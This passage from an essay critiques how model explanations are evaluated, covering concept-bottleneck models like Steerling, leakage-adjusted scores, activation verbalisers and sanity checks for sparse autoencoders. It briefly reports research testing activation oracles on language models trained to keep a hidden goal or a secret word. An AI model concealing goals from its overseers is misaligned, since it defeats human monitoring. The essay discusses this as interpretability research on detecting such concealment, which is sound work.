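So far the model has stayed the same while the names changed. Explanations can also differ because training could have produced a different, equally accurate model. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

Suppose that in a bank's old records, everyone who missed a payment also had an overdraft, and nobody else did. One model adds 8 points for missed payments and another adds 8 points for an overdraft. They make identical decisions on every old application, so no accuracy test on those records can distinguish them. If an applicant had both problems, the first model's explanation would be missed payments and the second's would be the overdraft. Both explanations are faithful to their own model. The choice of model matters when an applicant has an overdraft but has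 never missed a payment.

Guide Labs cites D'Amour and colleagues (2022) and Brunet and colleagues (2022) for the point that models with indistinguishable accuracy can work differently inside and give contradictory explanations for the same input. How much explanations vary also depends on the method used to produce them. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) compared explanations of Android malware detectors across similar classifiers. With LORE, a method that explains a decision as a list of rules, one app's explanations had a similarity of only 0.186, even though two of the classifiers differed by a single decision tree (99 trees against 100). LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, was the most stable of the five methods on four of the malware-detection datasets. Its similarity was about 0.85 when the task was to identify an app's malware family. Disagreement between explanations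 therefore doesn't always mean that the models differ.

Guide Labs addresses the Rashomon effect by fixing the concept library, and the way the output splits into concepts, before training. Two training runs would then at least describe their outputs in the same vocabulary, whereas sparse autoencoders learn different features from different random seeds. But the explanations could still disagree. One run might give "Risk and Danger" 1.2 points towards a word, while another gives it 0.1 and leaves the rest to discovered concepts. Training a smaller model twice from different seeds and comparing the top concepts for the same text would show how often this happens.

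### Empty explanations from a model with an AUC of 0.99

A small study from Madagascar is a more direct report of accurate models with poor explanations. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained three kinds of classifier to predict the severity of chronic malnutrition from 83 features, such as rainfall and rice production. All three had an AUC above 0.99 on the test data. (Here AUC measures how well the models predict the malnutrition class, not how well they detect concepts.)

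According to a footnote, reviewers accepted the paper for the International Conference on Applied Informatics and the team presented it there, but it was left out of the proceedings because the organisers didn't send the revision notice in time. The public version is a revised manuscript.

The clearest failure came when the team used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, to explain XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees. The model had an AUC of 0.992, but for some cases where it was nearly certain, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero.

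The study's scores are less convincing. Its robustness score measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. To avoid dividing by zero, the team added a tiny amount to every importance value, which turns a blank explanation (all zeros) into one that gives all 83 features equal weight. An explanation that is blank both before and after the input changes therefore gets a perfect score. XGBoost with SHAP had the study's highest robustness score, 0.978, and blank explanations may have raised it.

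The fidelity score has a worse problem. It is supposed to show whether the features that an explanation ranks highest matter to the model, and the formula is

fidelity = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top features)| / |*f*(*x*)|

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output. This is close to 1 when removing the features makes almost no difference, but Ralinirina and colleagues treat a value near 1 as good. They report 0.984 for LIME's top three features on a neural network and call those features "genuinely important". By their formula, removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average.

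XGBoost's fidelity with SHAP was 0.620 with either three or 82 features removed. The study took this as a sign that the score could no longer distinguish good explanations from bad. It could also mean that the model relied on a few features and SHAP had found them. The blank explanations are still a useful example, but with only 253 records, three of them in the mildest class, the study can't show how common the problem is.

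### What accuracy can show about cost

Benchmark accuracy is still good evidence of how much performance a developer gives up to make a model interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that this loss need not be large, though many researchers have assumed it is. She wrote that for tables of data with meaningful columns, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. She also argued from the Rashomon effect that if many different models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one of them is easy to understand.

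Her argument applies less easily to image and language models, whose inputs are pixels and words rather than meaningful columns. With five concepts per prediction, the method of De Santis and colleagues scored 73.70% on birds and 72.18% on ImageNet, compared with 76.67% and 76.15% for the ordinary classifiers. Its accuracy rose with more concepts, so keeping explanations short caused part of the gap.

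Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That is a respectable result, and it suggests that using concepts is unlikely to reduce accuracy severely. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, though, because the models also differ in their training text and in how they generate language. Some of the gap may also come from Steerling using less computation in training.

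Guide Labs' scaling experiments are a better comparison. The company trained small models of two kinds, word-by-word models and diffusion models like Steerling, on the same text with and without the concept module. It then fitted curves for how the loss (the error in predicting text) falls as computation grows. For word-by-word models, ten times the computation cut the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. Guide Labs concludes that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset to the scaling exponents and that its overhead doesn't grow with scale.

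The curves are steeper partly because the concept library is the same size in every model. The module therefore takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. Guide Labs acknowledges that this raises the smallest models' losses and makes the later improvement look faster. The fits also imply that, with unlimited computation, word-by-word models would have a loss of 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. This is hard to believe, because much of that remaining loss should come from the unpredictability of the text itself, which a concept module can't reduce.

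The paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the levels plotted for the small models span a factor of only about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computation as the highest of those levels. Its loss was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models, so the curve for models with concepts extends reasonably well. But the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts after the same training is still an extrapolation.

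Adding one component at a time makes it easier to measure how each affects accuracy. When Guide Labs repeated a short mid-training run with the steering exercises added, none of the five benchmark scores changed by more than 1.6 points, so the exercises reduced accuracy little, if at all.

However, a small loss of accuracy is encouraging only if the concepts mean something. VLG-CBM with "bird pizza" was also nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier. Guide Labs could check for this by training one of its billion-parameter models on concept labels randomly reassigned among passages. If that model matched the benchmark scores of one trained on the proper labels, the scores would still measure how much accuracy the concept module loses, but they wouldn't be evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

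## When a named concept only restates the obvious

If Guide Labs ran that experiment and the proper labels clearly won, Steerling-8B's concepts would mean something, but a list of them could still tell the user nothing new. A concept that the model detects and uses can have an accurate name that only repeats what the user has already read. This is a different fault from a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to pets, because an obvious name may be exactly right.

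### The savings question and the overheated plant

Guide Labs' own demonstration has this problem. A user asks, "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" Steerling replies that the choice is not easy, then makes one point under the heading "Risk" and another under "Diversification". Guide Labs lists the five concepts that contributed most to a passage of the answer. The last column compares each name with the conversation.

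| Concept | Contribution | What the reader can already see |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | 0.017 | The answer has "Risk" as a heading and mentions risk twice more |
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.011 | The question is about savings and a stock |
| Retail Speculative Trading | 0.0094 | Nobody mentions trading or speculation |
| Small Number Representations | 0.0085 | Perhaps "one stock", or the numbers of the list items |
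| Second-Person Address | 0.0064 | The answer says "you" and "your" |

Three of the five names add nothing about the advice. "Retail Speculative Trading" adds a little, because it suggests that the model grouped a saver's question with day trading. Someone could test that guess by asking the same question about a pension and checking whether the tone changes.

"Small Number Representations" is the only surprising concept name, but the reader can't tell whether it refers to "one stock" or to the "1." and "2." in the answer. Guide Labs could settle this by showing the concept's contribution at each token, which its software already computes.

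The way Guide Labs ranks concepts partly explains why so many of the names are obvious. The software adds up what each concept contributed to the tokens the model wrote, so a concept whose vector promotes "risk" gets credit every time the answer contains the word "risk". The better the vectors match their names, the more often the top-ranked names will repeat words from the answer.

The amounts are also small. The paper's formula gives them in points of output score, and removing 0.017 points from a token's score would lower its odds by less than 2%. If the display instead shows shares of the total, the five concepts together make up about 5% of that total.

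A sceptical reader of the release post described a case with higher stakes, in which a language model running an industrial control system raises the temperature until there is an accident. The input attribution highlights the prompt's description of the temperature control, and the concept attribution lists temperature, industrial processes and the syntax for calling software tools. The operator rewrites the description, turns down the temperature concept, and shows in a simulation that the model no longer makes the same decision. The reader asked whether a regulator should accept this as proof that the system is safe.

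Naming temperature as the concept involved would be weak proof that the explanation is good, because the investigators knew the accident involved temperature before anyone examined the model's internals. They need to know what made the model raise the temperature when it should have lowered it, and whether the same thing could happen under other conditions. The simulation covers only the conditions of the first accident.

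### Informativeness as better prediction

An explanation is informative if someone can predict the model better with it than without it. The comparison is with a reader who has the input and the output but no explanation. That reader already knows what the model did, so the thing to predict has to be some further behaviour, such as what the model would do if the input were different. In symbols:

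informativeness = average of [ log₂ *p*(*b* | *x*, *y*, *e*) − log₂ *p*(*b* | *x*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *e* the explanation and *b* the further behaviour. The first *p* is the probability the reader assigns to *b* after seeing the explanation, and the second is the probability without it. The result is in bits.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the controller would have overheated the plant if every sensor had been working. From the logs alone she gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Someone then tells her that the model's main concept was "temperature". Her probability stays at 0.5, so she has gained log₂(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 bits.

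If she learns instead that the model treated a missing sensor reading as a reading of zero, she might put 0.9 on "no accident". If a rerun with working sensors produces no accident, she gains log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits. If the plant overheats again, she loses 2.3 bits because she gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1, so a misleading explanation can score below an empty one.

### Scores that discount repetition

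Most published measures use an easier test, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output without seeing it. But an explanation that only stated the output, such as "the answer is C", would make the observer right every time, so these measures need a way to discount explanations that repeat the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a small language model, T5-Base, as the observer. For each question the observer makes three predictions: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking the answer. (This is a separate matter from concept leakage.) The method then works as follows:

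1. Split the questions into those whose explanations leak and those whose explanations don't.
2. In each group, subtract the observer's accuracy on the input alone from its accuracy with the explanation added.
3. Average the two differences, giving the groups equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 questions have leaking explanations. The observer gets 60 of those 80 right from the input alone and 76 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. Of the other 20, it gets 10 right from the input alone and 8 with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. The adjusted score is the average of the two changes, (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points. Without the adjustment, the explanations would seem to raise accuracy by 14 points, from 70% to 84%.

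On a set of common-sense questions, the adjustment reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and explanations written by people. Before the adjustment, the model's explanations let the observer predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the human ones. Afterward, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human ones 14.7. Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. The ratings did not track the adjusted scores.

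However, an explanation that only repeats the answer will still raise the observer's accuracy within the leaking group, and the averaging only limits how much this affects the score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline instead. They compare each reason with a "vacuous" one that joins the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous reason is that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One evaluator model sees only the vacuous reason *b*, and a second sees *b* together with the real reason *r*. The score is

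REV = log *p*(answer | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(answer | *b*)

Suppose the first evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6. If the reason "cold slows the bacteria that spoil food" raises this probability to 0.9, the score is ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41. A reason that repeats the statement leaves the probability at 0.6 and scores zero. A reason that points towards a different answer might lower it to 0.3 and score −0.69.

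The weakness is that the vacuous statement contains the answer. If the first evaluator learns to copy the answer from it and gives that answer a probability of 0.99, even a perfect reason can score no more than 0.01. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and proposes a score designed to make the evaluator ignore the words that reveal the answer.

RORA first trains a very simple model to guess the answer from the reason alone, then marks the words that model relies on most. A simple model can pick up giveaway phrases but can't follow an argument. A second model then rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False" while the correct answer stays the same. Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for depending on anything that changes between them. The RORA score is the log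 probability that this evaluator gives the right answer, minus the log probability from a model that sees only the question.

The test used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written reason is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses.

| Score | Human reason | Human reason plus the answer | Question restated as a fact | Answer only |
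|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three stages | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Without the safeguards, "The answer is True" scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 (ln 2) that an evaluator gains by going from a 50/50 guess to certainty. RORA cuts that score to 0.038 and hardly changes the score of the human reason. REV and leakage-adjusted simulatability both rank the human reason below the restated question, the mistake they were meant to prevent. The table comes from RORA's developers, but REV's low ceiling makes its result plausible.

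A high score on REV or RORA still doesn't mean that the model chose its answer for the reason it gave. Both measure how well a reason supports an answer, without examining the model that gave it. A clear account of how refrigeration works would score well even if the model had picked "refrigerator" because it was the longest option.

### Descriptions that could have come from the text

Claims about a model's internal activity are better compared with what someone could say from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to methods that put a target model's activity into words by inserting it into a second language model, the verbaliser, and asking that model a question. One method, Patchscopes, inserts the activity at a single token and usually needs no training. Another, LIT, inserts it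 at every token and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about it.

Earlier work had tested such methods on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to the same language model along with the original text, but with no activity from the target. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
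|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only model did at least as well on average, so these questions can't show that a verbaliser reports anything about the target beyond its input. In a second test, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activity, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most of the six. The verbaliser could therefore be recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

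To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. With wholly invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although a separate check confirmed that the target had learned the facts.

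The researchers also reversed the set-up and trained only the verbaliser on the invented people. It still named the right attributes between 12% and 50% of the time when given the activity of a target that had never learned them. This is strong evidence that a verbaliser can report its own knowledge as the target's. The researchers used models with 8 billion parameters, and they don't conclude that the approach is hopeless.

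Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *Activation Oracles*. They trained verbalisers on a much wider mix of tasks and tested them on models with secrets, such as a hidden goal or a word the model had been trained not to reveal. These oracles recovered information that was in the fine-tuned model but absent from the input text, even though they had never been trained on activity from a fine-tuned model. According to the team's summary post, also called *Activation Oracles*, the oracles beat every other method on two of three secret-keeping tests, but on the third they beat only the methods that look inside the model.

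This shows that verbalisers can do more than describe the input, but not that a given answer does. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles and attributed many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which an oracle decodes the text near the activity it receives and paraphrases it. Oracles can do this because much of their training consists of predicting words near that activity. The study also found that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details.

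Natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe a model's activity well enough for another model to rebuild it, have a related problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether their descriptions fit the right activity. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activity, but only 56% to 64% against fluent copies of itself with one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. A description can identify its activity perfectly by naming the subject of the conversation, which anyone with the transcript already knows. The finer details might be new, but this test could barely distinguish true ones from false ones.

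*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that, with the usual training, descriptions of a model's activations become more useful for predicting its behaviour but also add more details that the context doesn't support. A different training signal, which models the whole range of activity that fits a description, kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details. So even when descriptions become more informative, it isn't necessarily safe to believe every sentence in them.

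### Comparing Steerling with a topic classifier

The text-only comparison for Steerling is a topic classifier that reads the conversation and lists its main subjects. Guide Labs already has one in its annotation model, which sees only text and chooses from the same 33,732 concepts, so its labels could be compared directly with Steerling's.

The comparison also shows that detection and informativeness can conflict. If training made Steerling's concept scores match the annotator's labels perfectly, its detection AUC would be perfect, but anyone could get the same scores by running the annotator on the text, without looking inside Steerling. A list of the concepts present in a passage would then be no more informative than a list of its topics. Only the contributions would add information, because they depend on Steerling's concept vectors and output layer, which the annotator doesn't have.

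A first step would be to count how many of Steerling's top five concepts are also among the annotator's labels for the same passage. If four or five usually match, the display is mostly a topic list. But a low overlap wouldn't prove the display is useful, since five concepts picked at random would also rarely match.

The second step is therefore to test whether the concepts help predict Steerling's advice. Researchers could take 1,000 questions, change a detail in each, such as the sum of money or the user's age, and record whether the advice changes. They would give a predictor the original question and answer, along with the annotator's labels, and have it guess whether the advice changed. It would then guess again with Steerling's concepts and contributions added. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 71% would mean the concepts added almost no new information, while a rise to 80% would be a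 real gain, even if every concept name looked obvious.

In this test, the annotator's list serves the same purpose as REV's vacuous reason. It summarizes the text, and Steerling's list is scored only on what it adds to that summary. Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics include nothing similar.

Before training, LF-CBM, the earlier image classifier, drops any proposed concept whose name is too close in meaning to a class name. This prevents explanations such as "it is a waffle because it is waffle-like". The filter is harder to apply to a language model, whose "classes" are all the tokens it can write. Almost any plain concept name is close in meaning to one of those tokens, so the filter would remove most of them, including "Risk and Danger". Hiding a name only when its words appear in the conversation would be more practical, though the list would then leave out some of the largest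 contributions.

### Why this and not that

The answer to the savings question contains a mistake that a good explanation could help with. It uses the term "systemic risk" for the danger of having all one's money in one stock. That danger is usually called specific risk. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole financial system will fail.

The concept "Risk and Danger" doesn't help explain the mistake, because it would presumably favour both phrases equally. The useful question is why the model wrote "systemic" rather than "specific". Philosophers call an answer to this kind of question a contrastive explanation. It has to cite something that favoured one outcome over the other.

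Steerling's design makes this easy to calculate at a single position. With *s*, *v* and *w* again standing for a concept's score, its vector and a token's output weights, the concept's contribution to the contrast is

*s* × (*v*·*w*[systemic] − *v*·*w*[specific])

With invented numbers, and an invented concept called "Banking crises", the result might look like this:

| Concept | Adds to "systemic" | Adds to "specific" | Difference |
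|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Banking crises | 0.15 | 0.02 | +0.13 |

The ordinary ranking puts "Banking crises" last, so a top-two list would omit it. The contrastive ranking puts it first, which suggests that the model was drawing on what it had learned from text about financial crashes. A user could check this by suppressing the concept and asking again. The calculation covers only the model's last step, and it gets harder for whole sentences because the words being compared soon have different contexts. It also depends on choosing a sensible alternative word. If the alternative were "purple", "Risk and Danger" would again contribute a lot to the choice of "systemic".

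The usual example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*. When asked why opium puts people to sleep, a candidate doctor replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. The explanation "The model wrote about temperature because its temperature concept was active" can be criticized as empty for the same reason.

But the doctor's answer isn't completely empty. If a patient took opium dissolved in wine, the answer would attribute the effect to the opium rather than the wine, and a doctor could test that by giving the wine alone. However, the answer doesn't help anyone predict which other drugs would have the same effect or what would block it. An account of the receptors that opium acts on helps with both. Similarly, a concept name starts to explain something when people can use it to work out what they haven't yet observed.

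Whether Steerling's "Second-Person Address" concept passes this test may depend on what the user wants explained. It doesn't help explain why the model advised caution. It could help explain why the model wrote "you face" rather than "investors face", especially if the concept responds to "I" and "my" in the user's question. In that case, changing the question to "Should people put all their savings into one stock?" would change the wording of the answer.

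### What obvious names are good for

Users want obvious names for steering. Someone who turns up "Risk and Danger" expects more warnings, and a name that led to surprising results would be a bad one. Steerling also has an advantage here over a topic classifier, which can recognise a cautious answer but can't make the model write one. Guide Labs' steering results are therefore evidence that named concepts can be useful even when their names aren't informative.

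Obvious names also make concepts easier to search for. A bank that wanted to review every answer about speculative trading could search millions of stored conversations for that concept. This is a weaker argument for looking inside the model, because the annotator could do the same search on the text.

What counts as obvious also depends on the reader. A financial adviser learns nothing from "Retail Speculative Trading", but a first-time saver may not have realised that putting everything into one stock resembles speculation. An auditor who isn't allowed to read private conversations could learn a lot from a list of topics. The formula for informativeness uses a particular reader's probability without the explanation, so the same list can give one person 0 bits and another 2 bits. Automated scores also depend on the model that stands in for the reader. RORA gives the human-written reasons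 0.115 in its standard form and 0.381 when built on a different language model, DeBERTa.

This makes it hard to publish a single informativeness score for a model, but a developer can still describe its intended reader. Guide Labs presents its display beside the question and answer, so its reader can see both.

The concepts that Steerling learned on its own are the most likely to have informative names. Besides the ones for British spelling and for "you" in six languages, Guide Labs describes concepts for typing errors, for broken Unicode (the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a file), and for telling spelled-out numbers from digits. Some names in the savings example, such as "Small Number Representations", sound like they could belong to this group, but the display doesn't mark which concepts Steerling learned on its own.

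Guide Labs' evidence about these concepts is mostly about how clear they are. A language model rated each concept's "usefulness" out of 10 based on the concept's top tokens and label. Discovered and named concepts got similar ratings, mostly between 5 and 7. The model didn't use the concepts for any task, so the ratings only reflect how useful they look. The company also offers a game in which visitors match five names, such as "Wide-Angle Photography", to five groups of tokens. It says that if the matches feel obvious, "that's the point". The game is a reasonable test of whether the names are accurate, but a name can pass it just by restating its tokens.

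A discovered concept can also reveal something surprising about a model without explaining much about an answer. Steerling, for example, has a single concept for British spelling. But if that concept is active on an answer that contains "colour" and "organise", readers can already see that the spelling is British.

A "British spelling" concept would be informative if it affected something other than spelling. Suppose an American types "colour" in a question about a rental dispute, and the model tells her to see a solicitor and cites English law. From the text alone, she might think the model had confused two legal systems. If the concept made "solicitor" much more likely than "attorney", she would have a better guess, that her spelling had influenced the answer, and she could test it by changing "colour" to "color" and asking again.

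## Controls: random models and models whose workings are known

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests one sample known to be clean and one known to be infected. If either result is wrong, the lab can't trust its other results. Scores for explanations need the same two checks. A score should fall when a network has learned nothing worth explaining (a negative control), and it should be high when researchers already know the right explanation and supply it (a positive control). The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests damage only the labels, but most of the controls below change the network instead.

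### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and reportedly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis hadn't corrected for the fact that a scan tests thousands of places. If each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck, 10,000 of them will produce about 500 false hits.

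*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from BERT with random weights, a network that has learned nothing about language. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some measures of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is possible because even a random network turns the word "awful" into much the same numbers each time, so a probe can learn that those numbers go with bad reviews.

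Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but it doesn't rule out results that are far above chance yet no better than the same analysis would find in a random network. Ruling those out requires a comparison with the random network.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which shade the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so those maps can't be showing what the classifier learned. They may just trace outlines in the picture.

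### Random labels for probes

A negative control can also keep the trained network and give the probe a meaningless task. Hewitt and Liang proposed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe reads a network's activity and labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. It might do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the network encodes nothing about grammar.

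*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build the control. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "walk" might always be an adverb, and relabel all the text to match. These tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. In a made-up example, a probe that scores 97% on the real tags and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, and is much better evidence that the network encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that in part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

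Selectivity can be misleading, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes the language model with a prompt. It got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that random tags measure only the probe's ability to learn. A network's activity usually shows which word it is reading, and a method that extracts this information easily will also learn random tags easily. High accuracy on the control can therefore reflect information in the network as well as the probe's ability to learn.

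### Explanation scores for random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-network control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The study used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers trained SAEs on the trained model and on several versions with random weights. One version was the model before any training. For the others, they drew new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones.

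They also made a version that should fail completely. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input numbers with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so the same word never had the same numbers twice.

Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. To score a label, the researchers marked tokens in a set of passages and had Llama judge from the label whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the AUC of those judgments.

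In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version was near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores could distinguish trained from random networks, but its networks had only one layer.

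The features help to explain the overlap. One feature in a randomised network was active on the word "small", and its label began "Adjectives describing size". Random weights scramble the numbers for "small" in a similar way each time the word appears, so an SAE can still find a feature for it. The noise version removes that consistency.

A label like that is roughly right and deserves a decent score, but the score doesn't show whether the network learned the feature. Other labels were much worse. Another random feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions, but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

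Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that did separate the two kinds of network. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as features came to depend on more than single words, while in random models it tended to stay low. (A wide spread isn't good in itself, since the noise version had one too.)

The published replies are informal. A comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports the views of several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. They accepted the results but thought that the procedure for writing and scoring labels partly explained them. Their view is compatible with the paper, which doesn't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned. The paper was originally titled *Sparse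 Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title, which is about the metrics, fits the evidence better.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature and adds the active ones together. The researchers trained three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the second, they could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, so the SAE could learn only each feature's threshold and what the feature adds to the output.

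These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Variance explained | Detection by one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

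The first score measures how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature to recognise a concept such as a profession or a language. Guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still has Parisians speaking French. The automatic score for labels was 0.88 for the version kept near its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained version.

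Korznikov and colleagues base their conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs on scores from two different baselines. They cite one baseline's 0.69 for detection and another's 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs on both. But the first baseline scored only 0.55 for editing, and the second scored 0.66 for detection.

An editing score of 0.55 is also only slightly better than an edit that did nothing should get. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so doing nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and detected concepts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the equivalent trained SAE. This supports the researchers' view that the metric can't be used to certify an SAE, but it isn't evidence that random directions edit well.

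The baseline that did edit well was not very random, because its directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. Its similarity with the learned direction is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

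The paper's own significance tests also favour trained SAEs more than the word "match" suggests. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The safer conclusion is that large parts of these scores don't depend on a fully trained SAE. For instance, when the encoder was random, the detection score kept about 62% of its advantage over guessing (0.138 out of 0.221).

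Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides a way to check the gaps. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. For detection by one feature, that threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the 0.029 gap between 0.721 and 0.692. Averaging over three runs helps, but a gap that small is poor evidence for either a difference or a match. A newer version of the detection test uses 113 datasets instead of five and has a threshold of 0.004, so repeating the random baselines on it would give a clearer answer.

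Chanin also found that two scores in the same benchmark suite fell as SAEs trained, so by those scores an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

### Planted answers

For a positive control, researchers build something whose workings they know. The simplest version is artificial activity, which Korznikov and colleagues made by adding together known directions, usually about 20 at a time out of 3,200, with some directions much more common than others. They trained four types of SAE on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally seem respectable, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. A good score for rebuilding activity is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

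Chanin used artificial activity to check the benchmark scores. He could measure how well each SAE had recovered the true features, so he could see whether a score rose as recovery improved. One score, meant to measure how well an SAE can remove a misleading association, fell as recovery improved when he used it on large numbers of features.

A more ambitious control builds a whole algorithm into a model. Tracr converts a program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), so researchers know what each part does. These weights look unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains new transformers to follow the same internal steps. It contains 85 of these, plus one model trained to follow a simplified version of the steps that researchers believe GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. The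 benchmark tests whether a method finds the right parts of a network, not whether it names them correctly.

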